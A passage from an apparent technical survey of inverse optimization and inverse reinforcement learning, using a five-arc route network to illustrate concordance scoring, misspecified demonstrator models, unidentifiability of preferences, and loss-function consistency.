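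Chan, Eberg and colleagues find the absence of such loops medically sensible, since otherwise some sequence of activities would guarantee better survival. But the constraints rule out these loops whatever the records contain. Even if a second check-up helped patients, these costs could not reward the repetition itself. A repeat also has the same cost as the first time, because an arc's cost does not depend on the patient's earlier steps. Making it depend on them would require a separate node for every possible sequence of activities.

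### Swapping the labels on five arcs

On the five-arc network, **A**c = 0 leaves two arc costs free. If SA = u and AB = v, then SB = −u, AE = u − v and BE = v − u. If S-A-E is the only reference route, S-A-B-E costs 3v − 2u more than it and S-B-E costs 2v − 4u more. When neither difference is negative, the reference gap is zero and stage one cannot reduce it further. The costs that meet this condition fill the 125-degree wedge from the previous section.

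Now suppose that one traveller took S-A-B-E with a good outcome and another took S-B-E with a bad one. The weight D/S is 1, so stage two minimises

(3v − 2u) − (2v − 4u) = v + 2u.

Swapping the two labels reverses the sign. Five arcs give ten linear programs, of which five have no solution because they contradict the reference route. The others have these best values:

| Fixed arc cost | S-A-B-E good, S-B-E bad | Labels swapped |
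|---|---|---|
| SA = −1, or SB = 1 | −8/3 | 2 |
| AB = 1 | 1 | −2 |
| AE = −1, or BE = 1 | −2 | −1 |

The lowest value in each column gives the answer:

| Labels | SA | SB | AB | AE | BE | Gap of S-A-B-E | Gap of S-B-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-A-B-E good, S-B-E bad | −1 | 1 | −⅔ | −⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | 8/3 |
| Labels swapped | ½ | −½ | 1 | −½ | ½ | 2 | 0 |

S-A-E is a minimum-cost route in both rows, so both sets of costs fit the reference route perfectly. Everything else about the costs depends on the outcome labels. In each row, the route labelled good ties with the reference route, and the two rows would predict opposite detours if AE closed.

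The example also shows that fixing one arc in advance can change the inferred costs as well as simplify the computation. Suppose the analyst follows the colon cancer application and sets AE, the last arc of the reference route, to −1. With the original labels she gets SA −1, SB 1, AB 0, AE −1 and BE 1, which happen to be Mira's normalised costs. The gaps are now 2 for S-A-B-E and 4 for S-B-E, so the good-outcome route no longer ties with the reference.

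### A score from 0 to 1

Once they have the costs, Chan, Eberg and colleagues give each patient a concordance score, which measures how well the patient's route agrees with the recommendations:

score = 1 − (cost of the route − cost of the cheapest route) / (cost of the dearest walk − cost of the cheapest route).

A walk is a route that may visit the same node more than once. The highest-cost walk is chosen from all walks from start to end that have no more steps than the patient's route. A score of 1 means that the patient took a lowest-cost route, and a score of 0 means that the patient's route had the highest cost possible within that step limit.

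With the original labels, S-A-B-E scores 1 and S-B-E scores 0. With the labels swapped, S-A-B-E scores 0. S-B-E should then score 1 because it is a lowest-cost route, but the formula gives 0/0 because both two-arc routes have the same cost.

Dividing by the cost of the costliest walk of similar length can give routes with different costs the same score. Under Tom's costs, S-B-E costs 2 more than the cheapest route and S-A-B-E costs 7 more, but both score 0 because each is the costliest walk of its length or shorter. Chan, Eberg and colleagues acknowledge that a longer walk can even score higher than a shorter one. They accept this because a fixed divisor would have to exceed the cost of every future patient's route, which nobody can know in advance. They also check their results with the plain optimality gap.

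A route's score is relative to the lowest-cost route, which may not be a reference route. If stage one could not reduce every gap to zero, even some recommended routes score below 1.

Older measures of concordance count edits, such as the insertions, deletions or swaps of activities needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the recommended sequence has three activities. A patient who repeats the first activity adds one arc and misses none, while one who swaps the first two adds three arcs and misses three. A common version of edit distance counts one edit in both cases, but arc costs can distinguish them.

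Arc costs also allow an exact breakdown of the score. Chan, Eberg and colleagues prove that, when the reference route is a cheapest one, a route's score falls short of 1 by the sum of the costs of its detours, each divided by the score's denominator. A detour's cost is the cost of the arcs it adds minus the cost of the reference arcs it skips. S-A-B-E leaves the reference route at A and rejoins it at E, so its detour costs AB + BE − AE, which is 0 with the original labels and 2 with the labels swapped.

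### Strict priority or a weighted sum

The two stages give reference routes strict priority, since stage two cannot improve its objective by worsening the fit from stage one at all. An alternative is to use a single objective, λ times the squared reference gaps plus the stage-two objective. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu write data-driven inverse optimization in this general form, as a trade-off between misfit and a second aim that depends on the application.

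A large λ is equivalent to strict priority only in some problems. *Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studies convex problems in which a second objective chooses among the best solutions of a first. If the first objective rises at least in proportion to the distance from its best solutions, a finite weight gives exactly the same answer as strict priority. If it rises only with the square of the distance, the paper guarantees an approximation, and the weight needed for that guarantee doubles each time the permitted error halves. According to *On iteratively regularized first-order methods for simple bilevel optimization* (2025), the objective of a linear program rises in proportion to distance under certain conditions, while that of a least-squares problem can rise with the square of the distance.

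Because stage one squares the gaps, no finite weight on it reproduces the two-stage answer on the five-arc network. With the original labels and SA at −1, lowering AB by t below −⅔ improves the stage-two objective by t but puts the reference route's total 3t above that of S-A-B-E. The weighted sum therefore changes by −t + 9λt², which is lowest at t = 1/(18λ). This leaves the reference route with a gap of 1/(6λ), which is 1/6 when λ is 1 and 1/60 when λ is 10, and never reaches zero. If the analyst penalised the plain gap instead of its square, any λ above ⅓ would reproduce the two-stage answer exactly.

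Under the squared penalty, the reference route's gap also depends on the number of patients. With n patients on each of the two other routes, the gap is n/(6λ), up to a maximum of 1. At a fixed λ, collecting more patient records would therefore gradually overturn the panel's recommendation, unless the analyst used averages instead of sums. Under strict priority, the number of records does not affect the reference route.

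Strict priority has its own numerical difficulty because a solver finds the best reference gaps only approximately. A solver that tolerates an error of 0.0001 in a squared gap may accept a gap of 0.01. In *Convergence, Duality and Well-Posedness in Convex Bilevel Optimization*, Giang-Tran, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that such near-solutions can score better on the second objective than the true answer. In one of their examples, the true value is 0, but the values of increasingly accurate near-solutions approach −1. They prove that such a sequence cannot approach a wrong value if the set of true answers is closed and bounded. Here every arc cost lies between −1 and 1, so a more precise solver brings the costs closer to a true answer.

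The choice between the two designs depends mainly on how far the analyst trusts the panel. If the recommendations define what she wants to measure, strict priority is appropriate. If they are fallible evidence about which treatment works best, she needs a method that lets strong contrary evidence count, such as a weighted sum.

### How much the outcomes can change

When stage one has only one solution, the outcomes don't affect the costs. Suppose that S-A-E and S-A-B-E are both reference routes. They must tie, and the only costs that remain are those for the original labels, under which S-B-E costs 8/3 more. These costs would stay the same even if everyone on S-B-E did well. Stage two chose the same costs when S-A-B-E was only a route with one good outcome, so in that example a single fortunate traveller influenced the costs as much as a panel's recommendation would have.

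When stage one leaves a choice, stage two favours low costs for routes with above-average survival and high costs for the rest. After division by D, each route's gap is multiplied by the share of survivors who took that route minus the share of deceased patients who took it. This multiplier is positive exactly when the route's survival rate is above the rate for all patients. Stage two does not account for the reason for a route's survival rate, so a route that doctors reserve for healthier patients will look good.

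Survival rates, however, cannot correct a wrong reference route. Suppose that 100 patients take each of the three routes on the five-arc network, with S-A-E as the reference. Everyone on S-A-E dies, and half the patients on each of the other routes survive. Stage one requires S-A-E to be a cheapest route. Both alternatives have above-average survival, so stage two favours small gaps for both, but the normalization rules out a three-way tie. The total gap is smallest when S-A-B-E has a gap of 2 and S-B-E has none. The method therefore scores S-A-E as fully concordant, although everyone on it died, and gives the two alternatives opposite scores, although their survival rates are identical.

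Kitaoka instead treats flawed decisions as something to improve on, and looks for weights whose optimal solution beats the observed decision in every component. The method could in principle move away from a poor route, but only towards one that is better in every respect the analyst measures.

When the reference routes don't determine the costs, a very small difference in survival can. Suppose that 100 patients take S-A-B-E, 100 take S-B-E and nobody takes the reference route. If 51 survive on S-A-B-E and 50 on S-B-E, stage two returns the costs for the original labels, as it would if everyone had survived on S-A-B-E and nobody on S-B-E. If two more patients die on S-A-B-E, it returns the costs for the swapped labels. The objective is linear, so the size of the difference in survival affects its value but not which costs minimise it. Neither program tests whether the difference could be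 due to chance, so an analyst has to check that separately, for instance by scoring new patients, as Chan, Eberg and colleagues do.

The same freedom exists in real records. When Chan, Eberg and colleagues swapped the survivors and the deceased in stage two, the new costs fitted the reference routes just as well, but higher scores were now associated with higher mortality.

Labels that judge the decision itself would avoid part of this problem. *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* (Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, 2022) uses radiation treatment plans that an oncologist has accepted or rejected, but it uses these labels to infer the constraints that an acceptable plan must satisfy rather than an objective. On the five-arc network, this would mean closing S-B-E instead of giving it a high cost, and it would not show how S-A-B-E compares with S-A-E.

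Chan, Eberg and colleagues narrow the choice by adding clinicians' rankings as constraints. One constraint requires the cost assigned to an abdominal CT scan to be no higher than the cost assigned to a pelvic CT scan, because the clinicians consider the abdominal scan more important. Others rank whole stretches of a route, such as ways of finishing treatment after surgery. These constraints apply before stage two compares outcomes, so an error in a ranking would be as hard to correct as an error in a reference route.

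## What can be proved when demonstrators are not optimal

Without experts to say which routes to trust, an analyst has to rely on a model of how people behave. Most work on IRL uses one of three models, all of which assume that people are optimal or noisily optimal. Some failures of these models are harmless, but others lead to false conclusions that no amount of data will correct.

### Three standard models

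Two of the three models have already appeared. Under exact optimality, the demonstrator takes only the best actions, and under Boltzmann rationality she takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value. The third is maximum causal entropy. Skalse and Abate define it as the policy π that maximises the expected sum, over all steps t, of

γᵗ[R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ))].

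H is the entropy of the demonstrator's choice, which is highest when every action is equally likely.

The literature calls β the temperature, although a higher β means less noise. A higher weight α, by contrast, means more noise.

Suppose the arcs of the five-arc network now cost SA 1, SB 6, AB 1, AE 5 and BE 1. The models predict these shares of travellers on each route:

| Model | S-A-B-E (costs 3) | S-A-E (costs 6) | S-B-E (costs 7) |
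|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 93.5% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Maximum entropy, α = 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 34.4% | 25.5% | 40.1% |
| Maximum entropy, α = 10 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% |

With little noise, the two random models are almost the same. With a lot of noise, a Boltzmann traveller chooses between the edges at each node with nearly equal probability, so the highest-cost route becomes the most likely because it is the only one that starts with SB. On a network with deterministic moves and no discounting, a maximum-entropy traveller chooses whole routes with probability proportional to exp(−cost/α), so lower-cost routes are always more likely.

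A maximum-entropy traveller can still favour a worse first step. If S-B-E cost 6 and both routes through A cost 6.5, then with α = 1 she would go through A 55% of the time, because it lies on two fairly good routes. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough model of limited rationality, since someone who might miss a connection could sensibly prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several changes.

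### The traveller who does not know about AB

Random error averages out if the analyst has the right model of it. Suppose the analyst knows that Boltzmann travellers have β = 0.5. At A, the route through B is 3 shorter than AE, so about 82% of travellers choose it. The analyst can estimate this difference with a typical error of about 0.5 from 100 travellers, and about 0.05 from 10,000.

Now take a traveller who has never heard of AB. She chooses between S-A-E at 6 and S-B-E at 7, and takes S-A-E every time. An analyst who assumes exact optimality concludes that

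- SA + AE ≤ SB + BE, which is true, since 6 ≤ 7;
- AE ≤ AB + BE, which is false, since AE costs 5 and the way through B costs 2.

No observation of this traveller will ever contradict the false inequality. It fits her behaviour perfectly.

A noisy model makes matters worse because each repeated trip counts as new evidence. Suppose the analyst assumes β = 1 and considers two hypotheses, that the route through B is 3 shorter than AE (the truth) or that it is 3 longer. Each time the traveller takes AE, the odds shift towards the false hypothesis by a factor of e³, or about 20. If the analyst began with odds of a million to one in favour of the truth, five trips would make the false hypothesis more likely. After ten trips, the odds in its favour would be about ten million to one.

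In a mixed population, the estimate converges to the wrong value. If 60% of the travellers at A don't know about AB and the rest always take it, an analyst with β = 1 will infer that AE is better than AB by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. More data only reduce the sampling error around 0.4. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that a wrong behavioural model still yields a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's.

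Sometimes a model fits the demonstrations badly enough for an analyst to see that something is wrong with it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention, whose awareness of an object depends on whether it is ice, a cone or a parked car. The researchers generated 100 trajectories and fitted rewards to them, along with a temperature, a rate of random choice and a discount rate. In the scenario they chose, adjusting the rewards could not capture the driver's behaviour.

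The analyst may also lack information that the demonstrator had. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider records that omit something the decision-maker saw, as medical records often do. A driver who heard on the radio that AB was blocked would look just like the traveller who had never heard of AB. Their method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. The analyst can then see how much missing information she would have to assume, but she still has to judge whether it was really missing.

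A demonstrator who learns can correct a false belief through experience. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) tests this with a simulated demonstrator who chooses repeatedly among four options with unknown payoffs. When the inverse method made a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's prior beliefs for one option, its errors were largest early and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds, as the demonstrator's experience outweighed the prior. This would help with a traveller who explores, but not with one who never tries an unfamiliar turning and so never discovers AB.

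### How much error each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors each standard model tolerates when data are unlimited. The stricter of their two standards of success requires the inferred reward to rank all policies as the true reward does, while the weaker requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

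| What the analyst gets wrong | Exact optimality | Boltzmann | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of noise (β or α) | Not applicable | Full ranking survives | Full ranking survives |
| Form of the noise, with the best actions still the most likely | Nothing guaranteed | Optimal policies survive | Nothing guaranteed in general |
| Discount factor | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed |
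| Transition probabilities | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed |

The exact-optimality model tolerates no misspecification at all, because it treats every action the demonstrator takes as a best one.

Assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward. If the true β is 0.5 and the analyst assumes 1, she infers that the other two routes cost 1.5 and 2 more than S-A-B-E, when they actually cost 3 and 4 more. She still ranks the routes correctly, but her forecasts can be wrong after a new toll, as they were with the doubled costs in the first section. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the suboptimality of a demonstrator with the wrong temperature grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch does little harm.

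The Boltzmann model's second kind of tolerance is more useful for data of mixed quality. The model recovers the optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often in every state. If 30% of the travellers at A don't know about AB, the analyst will underestimate how much it saves but will still identify the best route. If 60% don't know, she will get the route wrong. The result depends on whether the majority at each node is right, which the analyst can't tell from the choices alone.

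The full ranking is easier to get wrong. A traveller might be careful at A (β = 1) but careless at S (β = 0.1). An analyst who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer that S-B-E costs only 0.4 more than the best route and S-A-E costs 3 more. She will then rank S-B-E second, when it is the worst route. Uneven skill can cause this error even if the demonstrator has no false beliefs and usually makes the right choice.

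### Small errors with large effects

In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that it may not. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be 0.5 away from the true one on their scale from 0 to 1, which means the two are almost unrelated. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

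The proof relies on the fact that potential shaping depends on the discount factor. If the analyst assumes γ₁ and the true factor is γ₂, shaping changes the return, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, by

(γ₁ − γ₂) × (the sum of γ₂ᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁) over all steps t).

The difference between the discount factors may be tiny, but the potential Φ can be as large as one likes.

For example, suppose that a fully informed traveller does not discount and takes S-A-B-E, but the analyst assumes γ = 0.99. The analyst could then infer these costs: SA 1, SB −390, AB −395, AE 5 and BE 401. With discounting, S-A-B-E costs about 2.97, S-A-E 5.95 and S-B-E 6.99, so the observed route is the cheapest. Without discounting, the totals are 7, 6 and 11, so S-A-E is the cheapest under the inferred costs.

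Wrong probabilities can have the same effect. If AB costs −39 on a clear day and 361 in a traffic jam, raising the probability of a jam from 10% to 11% raises AB's expected cost from 1 to 5.

Such costs are unrealistic for roads. If every arc had to cost between 0 and 10, discounting at 0.99 could change the total for a route by at most 0.3, and an error of one percentage point in the probability of a jam could change the expected cost of AB by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate recognise that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward must then lie within the restricted set. This is a minor concern for road costs but a serious one when the analyst knows little about the objective.

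Skalse and Abate also consider small changes in behaviour of any kind. They prove that a behavioural model is robust to such changes if and only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. No continuous model meets this condition, and the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are both continuous. For example, a Boltzmann traveller with β = 1 takes a road 50.25% of the time if it is better than the alternative by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. A bias of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference.

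This rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, but it matters less when preferences are strong. For example, a fully informed Boltzmann traveller with β = 1 chooses AB over AE about 95% of the time, and a slight bias would not reverse that preference.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too prove a negative result: for any data set with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator very close to the assumed model for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. But this demonstrator is contrived, with biases at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Under a further assumption, strong log-concavity, they prove that

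expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the demonstrator and the model.

The divergence measures how badly the assumed model, given the true reward, predicts the demonstrator's choices. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices changes with the reward parameters. If the assumption holds, any improvement in the model gives a tighter bound on the error.

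Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two sets of reward parameters is a poor guide to whether the rewards favour the same behaviour. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward and do not establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails, although many natural biases in their experiments satisfied it.

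The traveller who doesn't know about AB falls outside the theorem. Her choices do not respond to the cost of AB, so c would have to be zero. Even without this problem, the bound would guarantee little. Her ignorance concerns a single road, but it is a large misspecification, because the Boltzmann model with the true costs and β = 1 gives her choice at A a probability of less than 5%.

### Getting the options wrong

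A robot can infer the wrong objective if it is mistaken about the choice set, the options the demonstrator was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

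Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the assumed choice set relates to the real one, and by whether the best option was available to the person. They simulated people and robots in four grid worlds containing lava, with 24 pairs of choice sets for each kind of error. Regret is the reward the robot loses by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.

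| Best option is in | Assumed set, compared with the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both sets | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both sets | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Assumed set only | Larger | 0.228 |
| Assumed set only | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a typical mistake did not change what the robot did. A few very large regrets account for the high mean in the last row, where the worst was 24.7.

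A proof by Freedman and colleagues partly explains the near-zero figures. It shows that expected regret is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from the real set as from the assumed one, and if swapping the two sets gives an equally likely case. Each harmful error is then offset by an equally likely helpful one of the same size. The second condition fails when an analyst systematically overestimates what people know.

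The traveller who doesn't know about AB belongs in the fourth row, because the analyst's set contains both routes the traveller knows plus a better one. Comparing S-A-E with S-B-E still yields a true inequality. If the analyst also wrongly believes that SB is closed, the case moves to the last row. The analyst then thinks the traveller chose between S-A-E and S-A-B-E. S-A-E is actually the more expensive of the two, so the traveller's choice is the worst in the assumed set, and everything the analyst infers from it is the opposite of the truth.

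Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, since this makes the disastrous last case less likely. But the same assumption led the analyst to credit the traveller with knowing AB. It would have been better for her to leave AB out and learn nothing about its cost than to learn something false.

### Rational, anti-rational and aimless planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate a demonstrator's objective from the behavioural model. An analyst who infers both together, because fixed models are so often wrong, therefore needs assumptions or evidence beyond the observed behaviour to tell them apart.

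Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. The analyst sees only the resulting policy. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. This holds even if the analyst knows the person's full policy, so further observation doesn't help.

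Here are five explanations of a traveller who takes S-A-E. Costs are in the order SA, SB, AB, AE, BE.

| Planner | Costs | Best route by those costs |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the cheapest route she knows, unaware of AB | 1, 6, 1, 5, 1 | S-A-B-E |
| Knows every route and takes the cheapest | 1, 6, 5, 5, 1 | S-A-E |
| Knows every route and takes the most expensive | −1, −6, −5, −5, −1 | S-A-B-E and S-B-E tie |
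| Takes S-A-E whatever the costs are | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | All routes tie |
| Takes the most expensive route she knows, unaware of AB | −1, −6, −1, −5, −1 | S-B-E |

A navigation app designed to help her would give different advice in almost every row. In the last row, it would send her along S-B-E, the worst route by her true costs.

Earlier identifiability results showed that observing the demonstrator in more environments could resolve the ambiguity, but here that is not enough. Closing AE would expose the planner who always takes S-A-E, but it would not separate the first row from the last, because someone who minimises a cost and someone who maximises its negative behave identically on every network, whatever the tolls and closures.

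One could object that some of these explanations are contrived and that the analyst should prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps.

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour already contain a description of the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it.
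2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores its reward, or a reward of 1 for whatever the person does combined with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A few lines also suffice to put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, so the true pair and its negative are about equally simple.

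A programming language could make either member of such a pair slightly shorter, so the result holds only for languages in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the problem remains if the measure of simplicity includes running time.

They argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is plausible for people in general, but less so for a traveller whose only fault is not knowing one road. The argument from minus signs does not depend on this claim.

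### Assumptions that data cannot supply

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these beliefs did not come from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. In practice, an analyst has to decide which assumptions to add.

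One possible assumption is that demonstrators are close to optimal. This excludes the anti-rational planners in the table, but it also favours the second row over the first, because a fully informed traveller for whom AB has a high cost is closer to optimal than an ignorant one for whom it has a low cost. The assumption therefore makes it easier to mistake a traveller's ignorance for a high cost on AB.

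Another approach is to fix part of the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, under the usual choice model, the reward can be identified exactly if the analyst knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. This removes the freedom to shift rewards between states. Knowing such a policy does not distinguish a reward from its negative, since a policy that earns zero under one also earns zero under the other.

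Examining how a person makes decisions would sometimes reveal their objective. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice plays poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These goals are opposites, but either would explain the call. If her decision procedure computes the odds from the cards, she wants the money. This test works only if the analyst knows what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to determine for a human brain.

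Inferring beliefs requires the same care as inferring goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly reveals an AI system's model of the world. It therefore derives the set of actions the system might take under changed conditions, instead of a single prediction. For the traveller, the set would contain both S-A-E and S-A-B-E if someone put up a sign to AB.

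Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the analyst knows which bias is involved. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about the rewards, but an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites similar findings for people who are uncertain, and for methods that explicitly learn how people fall short of optimal behaviour.

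### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with a neural network. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and proposed two methods that each relied on a further assumption. In the first, the analyst knows the true reward in some tasks, learns the planner from those and then infers the rewards in the rest. In the second, she knows no rewards, so she starts the network as an optimal planner and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

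They tested both methods on 12 simulated demonstrators in random mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Six were free of noise: one optimal, one short-sighted, two who discounted the future inconsistently, one overconfident about risk and one underconfident about it. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the method with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

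| Method | Score, all 12 demonstrators | Score, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

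The bottom row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without an assumption about rationality, the network predicted behaviour better than any other method in the table but recovered almost nothing of the objective. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worst at recovering the objective.

Learning the planner beat both fixed models on average under either assumption. However, the network planned poorly. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimality, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%. The exact algorithm also beat the learned planners on all five noiseless biased demonstrators, even though its assumption was false for them, but it scored only 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator.

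The mazes made it easy to score well despite the demonstrator's bias. As Shah and colleagues suggest, a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however odd the path, and knowing that square is enough for a high score. Bias matters more when inferring route costs, because the analyst wants to explain the path itself. The tests also involved no real people, and every demonstrator had the same bias in every maze. That assumption would fail for a driver who knows every street in her own district but only the main roads in the next one.

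## Simulated tests of inverse optimization on imperfect decisions

When no set of costs makes every observed decision optimal, an inverse method needs a loss function, which scores how badly a set of costs fits the data. The method returns the costs with the lowest score. Researchers can test a loss function by choosing the true costs, simulating imperfect decisions and comparing the inferred costs with the true ones. In some of these tests, adding data made the inferred costs less accurate.

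### Four loss functions

Three of the common loss functions build on ideas from earlier sections:

- The *suboptimality loss* is the average optimality gap of the observed decisions.
- The *decision distance* is the average squared distance from each observed decision to the nearest decision that the costs make optimal. For two routes, it counts the arcs that only one of them uses.
- The *optimality residual* measures how far the observed decisions violate the optimality conditions, which for routes are the two conditions on node prices.

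Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, took a fourth from machine learning, where it serves for classification and ranking. They add a penalty to the forward problem, so that the decision-maker minimises c′x + λΩ(x). Here Ω(x) is usually half the sum of the squared flows, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The *Fenchel-Young loss* of an observed decision y is its optimality gap in this new problem:

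[c′y + λΩ(y)] − the minimum over x of [c′x + λΩ(x)].

With λ = 0 this is the suboptimality loss. With a positive λ, the penalised problem has exactly one solution, often a mixture of routes, which changes smoothly with the costs. The slope of the loss with respect to the costs is y minus that solution, so a computer can fit the costs in many small steps that each take little computation. The fitting stops when the penalised solutions match the observed decisions on average.

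### Two routes and one weight

Route P takes 1 unit of time and has a toll of 3, while route Q takes 3 units of time and has a toll of 1. A traveller puts weight w on time and 1 − w on the toll, so the weighted total is 3 − 2w for P and 1 + 2w for Q. P has the lower total if w is above 0.5. She takes P on 80% of her trips.

| Method | Inferred w |
|---|---|
| Suboptimality loss | 0.5 |
| Optimality residual | 0.5 |
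| Decision distance, excluding ties | Anything above 0.5 |
| Fenchel-Young loss, λ = 0.1 | 0.515 |
| Fenchel-Young loss, λ = 1 | 0.65 |
| Logit model, β = 1 | 0.85 |

At w = 0.5 both routes cost 2, so every trip is optimal and the suboptimality loss is zero. At any higher weight, the trips on Q have a gap of 4w − 2. The method therefore picks w = 0.5, the only weight that doesn't predict which route she will choose, even though she chose P four times out of five.

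The decision distance depends only on which route is best. If P is best, 20% of trips are on the wrong route, and if Q is best, 80% are. All weights above 0.5 are therefore equally good. Under the literal definition, the distance is zero at exactly 0.5, because every trip then lies on an optimal route. The theory's assumption that ties have probability zero excludes this case, and it is reasonable when times and tolls vary continuously from trip to trip.

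The logit model (the Boltzmann model for a single choice) uses the size of the majority. With β = 1, odds of 4 to 1 require a cost difference of log 4 ≈ 1.39, and solving 4w − 2 = 1.39 gives w ≈ 0.85. With β = 2, the same trips give w ≈ 0.67. The Fenchel-Young estimate depends on λ in a similar way. If entropy replaces the squares in its penalty, it becomes the logit estimate with β = 1/λ.

Observing the same trip repeatedly can't show which of these weights is right. A traveller with w = 0.85 and β = 1 takes P on 80% of trips, and so does one with w = 0.6 and β of about 3.5. If the toll on P rises from 3 to 4, the first still takes it 77% of the time, but the second only 50%. Observing choices at two tolls is therefore enough to determine both the weight and the amount of noise, if the logit model is correct.

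Varying the toll also removes the perfect fit at 0.5, because no single weight makes the routes tie at both tolls. It does not fix the suboptimality loss, which gives w = 0.6 for both travellers when each toll has the same number of trips. The average gap is piecewise linear in w, and its slope changes only where two routes tie, so it is usually lowest at a tie.

### Which losses find the true costs

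A method is statistically consistent if its estimates approach the right answer as the amount of data grows. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, distinguish two kinds of consistency. A risk-consistent method's predictions approach the best that any costs of the assumed form can give. An estimation-consistent method's estimates approach the true costs, which is possible only if the assumed form is correct and the data can identify the costs.

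They prove that minimising the decision distance is consistent in both senses under their noise model, in which each record is the optimal decision plus random error. They also prove that two established methods, minimising the optimality residual and minimising the violation of a variational inequality, are inconsistent. For linear objectives, this violation is the suboptimality loss.

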